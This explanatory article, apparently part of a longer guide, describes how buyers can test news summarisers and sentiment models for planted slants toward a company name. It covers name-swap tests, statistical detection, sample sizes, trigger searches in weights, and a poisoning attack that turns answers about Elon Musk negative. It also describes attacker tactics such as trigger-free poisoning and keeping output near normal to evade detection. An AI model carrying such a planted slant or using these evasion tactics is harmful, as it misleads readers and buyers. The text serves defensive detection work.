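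A tester who swaps one company's name for another must change every form of the name, as well as details such as the chief executive and the ships, or the model may still recognise the company. Some sentences become false after a swap. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) excluded sentences such as one calling Donald Trump the US president, which would be misleading with another politician's name.

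If another language model rates the summaries, it may also be biased towards Tarrow, so the tester should replace both names with a placeholder before rating them. It also helps to count omissions, such as how often each set of summaries leaves out the injured crew.

### A detection method for spun summarisers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built an early statistical version of this test to catch summarisers that an attacker has trained to favour a name. The tester needs access only to the model's outputs, but must supply a list of names an attacker might have chosen. Software inserts each name into a set of test articles, has the model summarise the original and altered versions, and converts both summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The distance between the two lists measures how much the name changed the summary.

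Averaging the distances over all the articles gives one number, x, for each name. The method flags a name if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

where M is the median of x across all the names and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the names from M. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Medians suit this purpose because one extreme name barely affects them.

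The researchers tried the method on three summarisers, each trained to slant its output in a different way when an article mentioned Twitter. From a list of 40 Fortune 500 company names, the method correctly picked out "Twitter", but "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the two names have similar meanings to the model. A close competitor can therefore be a poor comparison, since the model may also give it some of the planted praise.

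The method measures any change in the summaries, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else. Someone still has to read the summaries of a flagged name to find out what changed. An attacker could try to avoid detection by training the model to keep its summaries close to normal, but this weakens the slant. At the most cautious setting in the paper, the slant disappeared, with 40.8 per cent of summaries positive when the trigger was present and 40.9 per cent when it was absent.

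### How many articles a test needs

A buyer who suspects one name can run a much smaller test and simply count positive summaries. The usual formula for comparing two independent groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of articles in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the positive shares for the comparison name and the suspect name. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For the shift from 41.2 to 65.3 per cent that spinning produced on BBC articles, this gives

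n = 7.85 × (0.242 + 0.227) / 0.241² ≈ 64

Smaller shifts need many more articles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference:

| Positive share | Shift in points | Articles per group |
|---|---|---|
| 41.2 to 65.3 per cent (attacker trained the summariser) | 24.1 | 64 |
| 41.2 to 53.7 per cent (victim trained on a poisoned dataset) | 12.5 | 247 |
| 41.2 to 46.2 per cent (hypothetical) | 5.0 | about 1,540 |

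*Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, uses a slightly different approximation that gives 67 articles instead of 64.

These figures assume that each name gets its own set of articles. A name-swap test can be more sensitive if it uses the same articles for both names and analyses the difference within each pair, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models. Some articles are gloomier than others, and pairing removes that source of noise. If the two summaries of an article got different ratings only 20 per cent of the time, about 630 articles would be enough to detect the 5-point shift. Summarising each article several times and averaging the ratings also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing and averaging can reveal differences several times smaller.

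*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several safeguards that would also suit a name-swap test. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how large a difference arises by chance. Another is a positive control, a case with a known effect. A newspaper could create one by openly telling the summariser to flatter Calder and checking that its scoring method detects the flattery. The newspaper should also decide in advance how large a slant it would tolerate, because otherwise a test with too few articles could find nothing and be mistaken for a clean result.

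Related articles should count as one. If ten newspapers ran the same agency report, the ten copies don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

### When the list has thousands of names

A bank's sentiment feed may cover 5,000 companies. If the bank tests each one with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it should expect about 250 alarms even if the model treats every company alike. The threshold of 2.24 in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method is stricter, but if scores follow a bell curve, about 1.25 per cent of ordinary names will still exceed it. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among 40 names is 40 per cent, and a test of 5,000 names would produce about 60.

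The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of names. For 5,000 names, this replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 4.42. Detecting the large slant then takes 224 articles per name instead of 64, or more than a million summaries in total. Detecting the 5-point slant takes about 5,430 articles per name, or 27 million summaries. Skipping the correction saves money but produces unreliable findings. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant after a correction of this kind.

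The bank can test with less work by running a small test on every name, then retesting only the flagged names on new articles. At the 5 per cent level, each round cuts the number of false alarms to a twentieth, leaving 250 after the first round, about 12 after the second and fewer than one after the third. But if each round has an 80 per cent chance of catching a real slant, a slanted name will be flagged in all three only about half the time. The later rounds should therefore use more articles per name, which is practical because few names remain.

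None of this helps if the attacker's chosen name isn't on the list.

### Searching a model's weights with ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* tests whether someone can find a planted trigger without a list of candidates. The benchmark contains about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has a model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as hostile answers, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

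The most successful method is a brute-force search. Software inserts about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The researchers also added the planted trigger to the pool, which a real tester couldn't do without already knowing it. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that try to construct the trigger using the model's gradients never found it.

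*ToxScreen* gives no overall false-alarm rate, and the rate varies a lot. In one model that was supposed to label harmful messages as unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the label to safe, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking meant little. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

To separate planted triggers from other disruptive tokens, the researchers measured how strongly the input and the weights interact to produce a behaviour. Planted triggers reduced this interaction more than other tokens did. When the researchers kept only tokens that reduced it to 80 per cent or less of its normal level, they removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The test requires access to the model's weights, so a newspaper that rents a summariser over the internet can't run it.

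The attack closest to a news slant trained models to answer questions about Elon Musk negatively. Its training examples paired neutral questions about him with negative answers and contained no trigger word. With the strongest version of the attack on each of six models, between 55 and 100 per cent of the answers that discussed him were negative. *ToxScreen* calls this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a search through tokens can't reveal it unless the tester already suspects the target.

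Someone who suspected that Musk was the target would probably notice the hostility after a few dozen questions. It would be harder to show that anyone had planted it. In the published comparison, at most 3 per cent of answers were negative, but the prompts didn't mention Musk, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an unpoisoned model criticises him.

### The lack of a neutral baseline

A clean model also treats names differently, because it has read different things about them. The gap that a name-swap test measures is roughly

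gap = effect of reputation + effect of planted text + chance

More articles reduce the chance component, but can't separate the other two.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of US presidents in more than 240,000 news articles and ran the articles through four ordinary summarisers. The three that wrote their own sentences mentioned Trump by name less often than Biden, Obama or Bush in summaries of the same articles. Most of the summarisers used the title "Vice President" more for Biden, even for articles from 2021, when he was president. The three that wrote their own sentences had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, so old articles are a much more likely cause of these differences than an attacker.

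Sentiment ratings have the same problem. Elbouanani and colleagues put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and had seven models rate the sentiment towards each politician in six languages. Every model rated the same sentence differently depending on the name. The models generally favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over far-right ones, and larger models did so more strongly.

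*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) tested seven models by having them rate Japanese earnings reports from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name in the prompt. Adding the name changed about 18 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings and 33 per cent of GPT-3.5's, usually by one point. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, which a null test, repeating the same prompt, would have shown.

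A name can sometimes affect the output for good reason. A $30 million repair bill could ruin a small ferry operator but hardly matter to a shipping giant, so an investor may want a sentiment model to use information about the company that isn't in the article. A news summary has less reason to depend on anything outside the article, though Zhou and Tan deliberately leave open what an ideal summariser would do. A newspaper can reject a summariser whose summaries favour Tarrow without finding out why they do.

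### Invented names

An invented company has no reputation, so it is closer to a neutral baseline. Elbouanani and colleagues gave each politician a fictional counterpart of the same gender, age and country. The political differences largely disappeared, but women's names still received slightly better ratings than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names received worse ratings. A tester should therefore use many invented names that resemble the real one and check whether Tarrow's rating falls outside their range.

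If the model treats a real company differently from an invented one, the result is most suspicious when the real company is obscure. Decades of news coverage could explain a large gap for a famous company, but the model should treat a small company with hardly any honest text about it almost the same as an invented one.

Invented names can also serve as a defence. A newspaper could hide the trigger from a poisoned model by replacing "Tarrow" with an invented name in the article and restoring the real name in the summary. In the politician study, this kind of replacement made ratings more consistent and slightly more accurate in most cases. The defence would fail if the model could identify Tarrow from its routes or chief executive, and it would remove background knowledge that a financial model might need.

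### Comparing versions and suppliers

Reputations usually change slowly, so a buyer can also look for a sudden change between versions of a model. These illustrative figures are percentages of positive summaries of the same articles:

| Model | Tarrow | Average of several competitors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's old version | 44 | 41 | 3 |
| Supplier's new version | 58 | 42 | 16 |
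| Another supplier's model | 46 | 42 | 4 |

The gap grew by 13 points with the new version, while the competitors' ratings barely moved. That would justify asking the supplier what had changed in the training data. The cause could be innocent, such as a year of good news about Tarrow in the new corpus. If both versions contain the same planted slant, comparing them won't reveal it.

A tester with access to an earlier model can also search for a hidden preference without a list of names. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) attached a small component to the earlier model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly picked up the strongest consistent one. A preference that the suspect model showed only on the relevant topic then began to appear in answers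 on unrelated topics.

One of Talaei and colleagues' models had a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. An automated auditor that didn't know what to look for found the preference in 33 per cent of sessions with the suspect model, and in every session after the amplification. With the Qwen3 model family, the rate rose only from 8 to 47 per cent. The method needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Talaei and colleagues planted their preferences by training one model to imitate another, and they warn that the amplification may be weaker for preferences planted through data poisoning.

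Comparing suppliers is easier because it only requires paying for two services, but a name can push different models' ratings in opposite directions even without an attack. Nakagawa and colleagues found that adding the company's name raised GPT-4o's rating almost three times as often as it lowered it, but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's rating about five times as often as it raised it. A tester should therefore compare the gap between Tarrow's ratings and its competitors' ratings across suppliers, as in the table, rather than the raw ratings.

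An unusual gap in only one supplier's model suggests a cause in that supplier's data or training. Similar gaps in every supplier's model could reflect a real reputation, or they could come from planted pages that all the suppliers collected from the same web archive.
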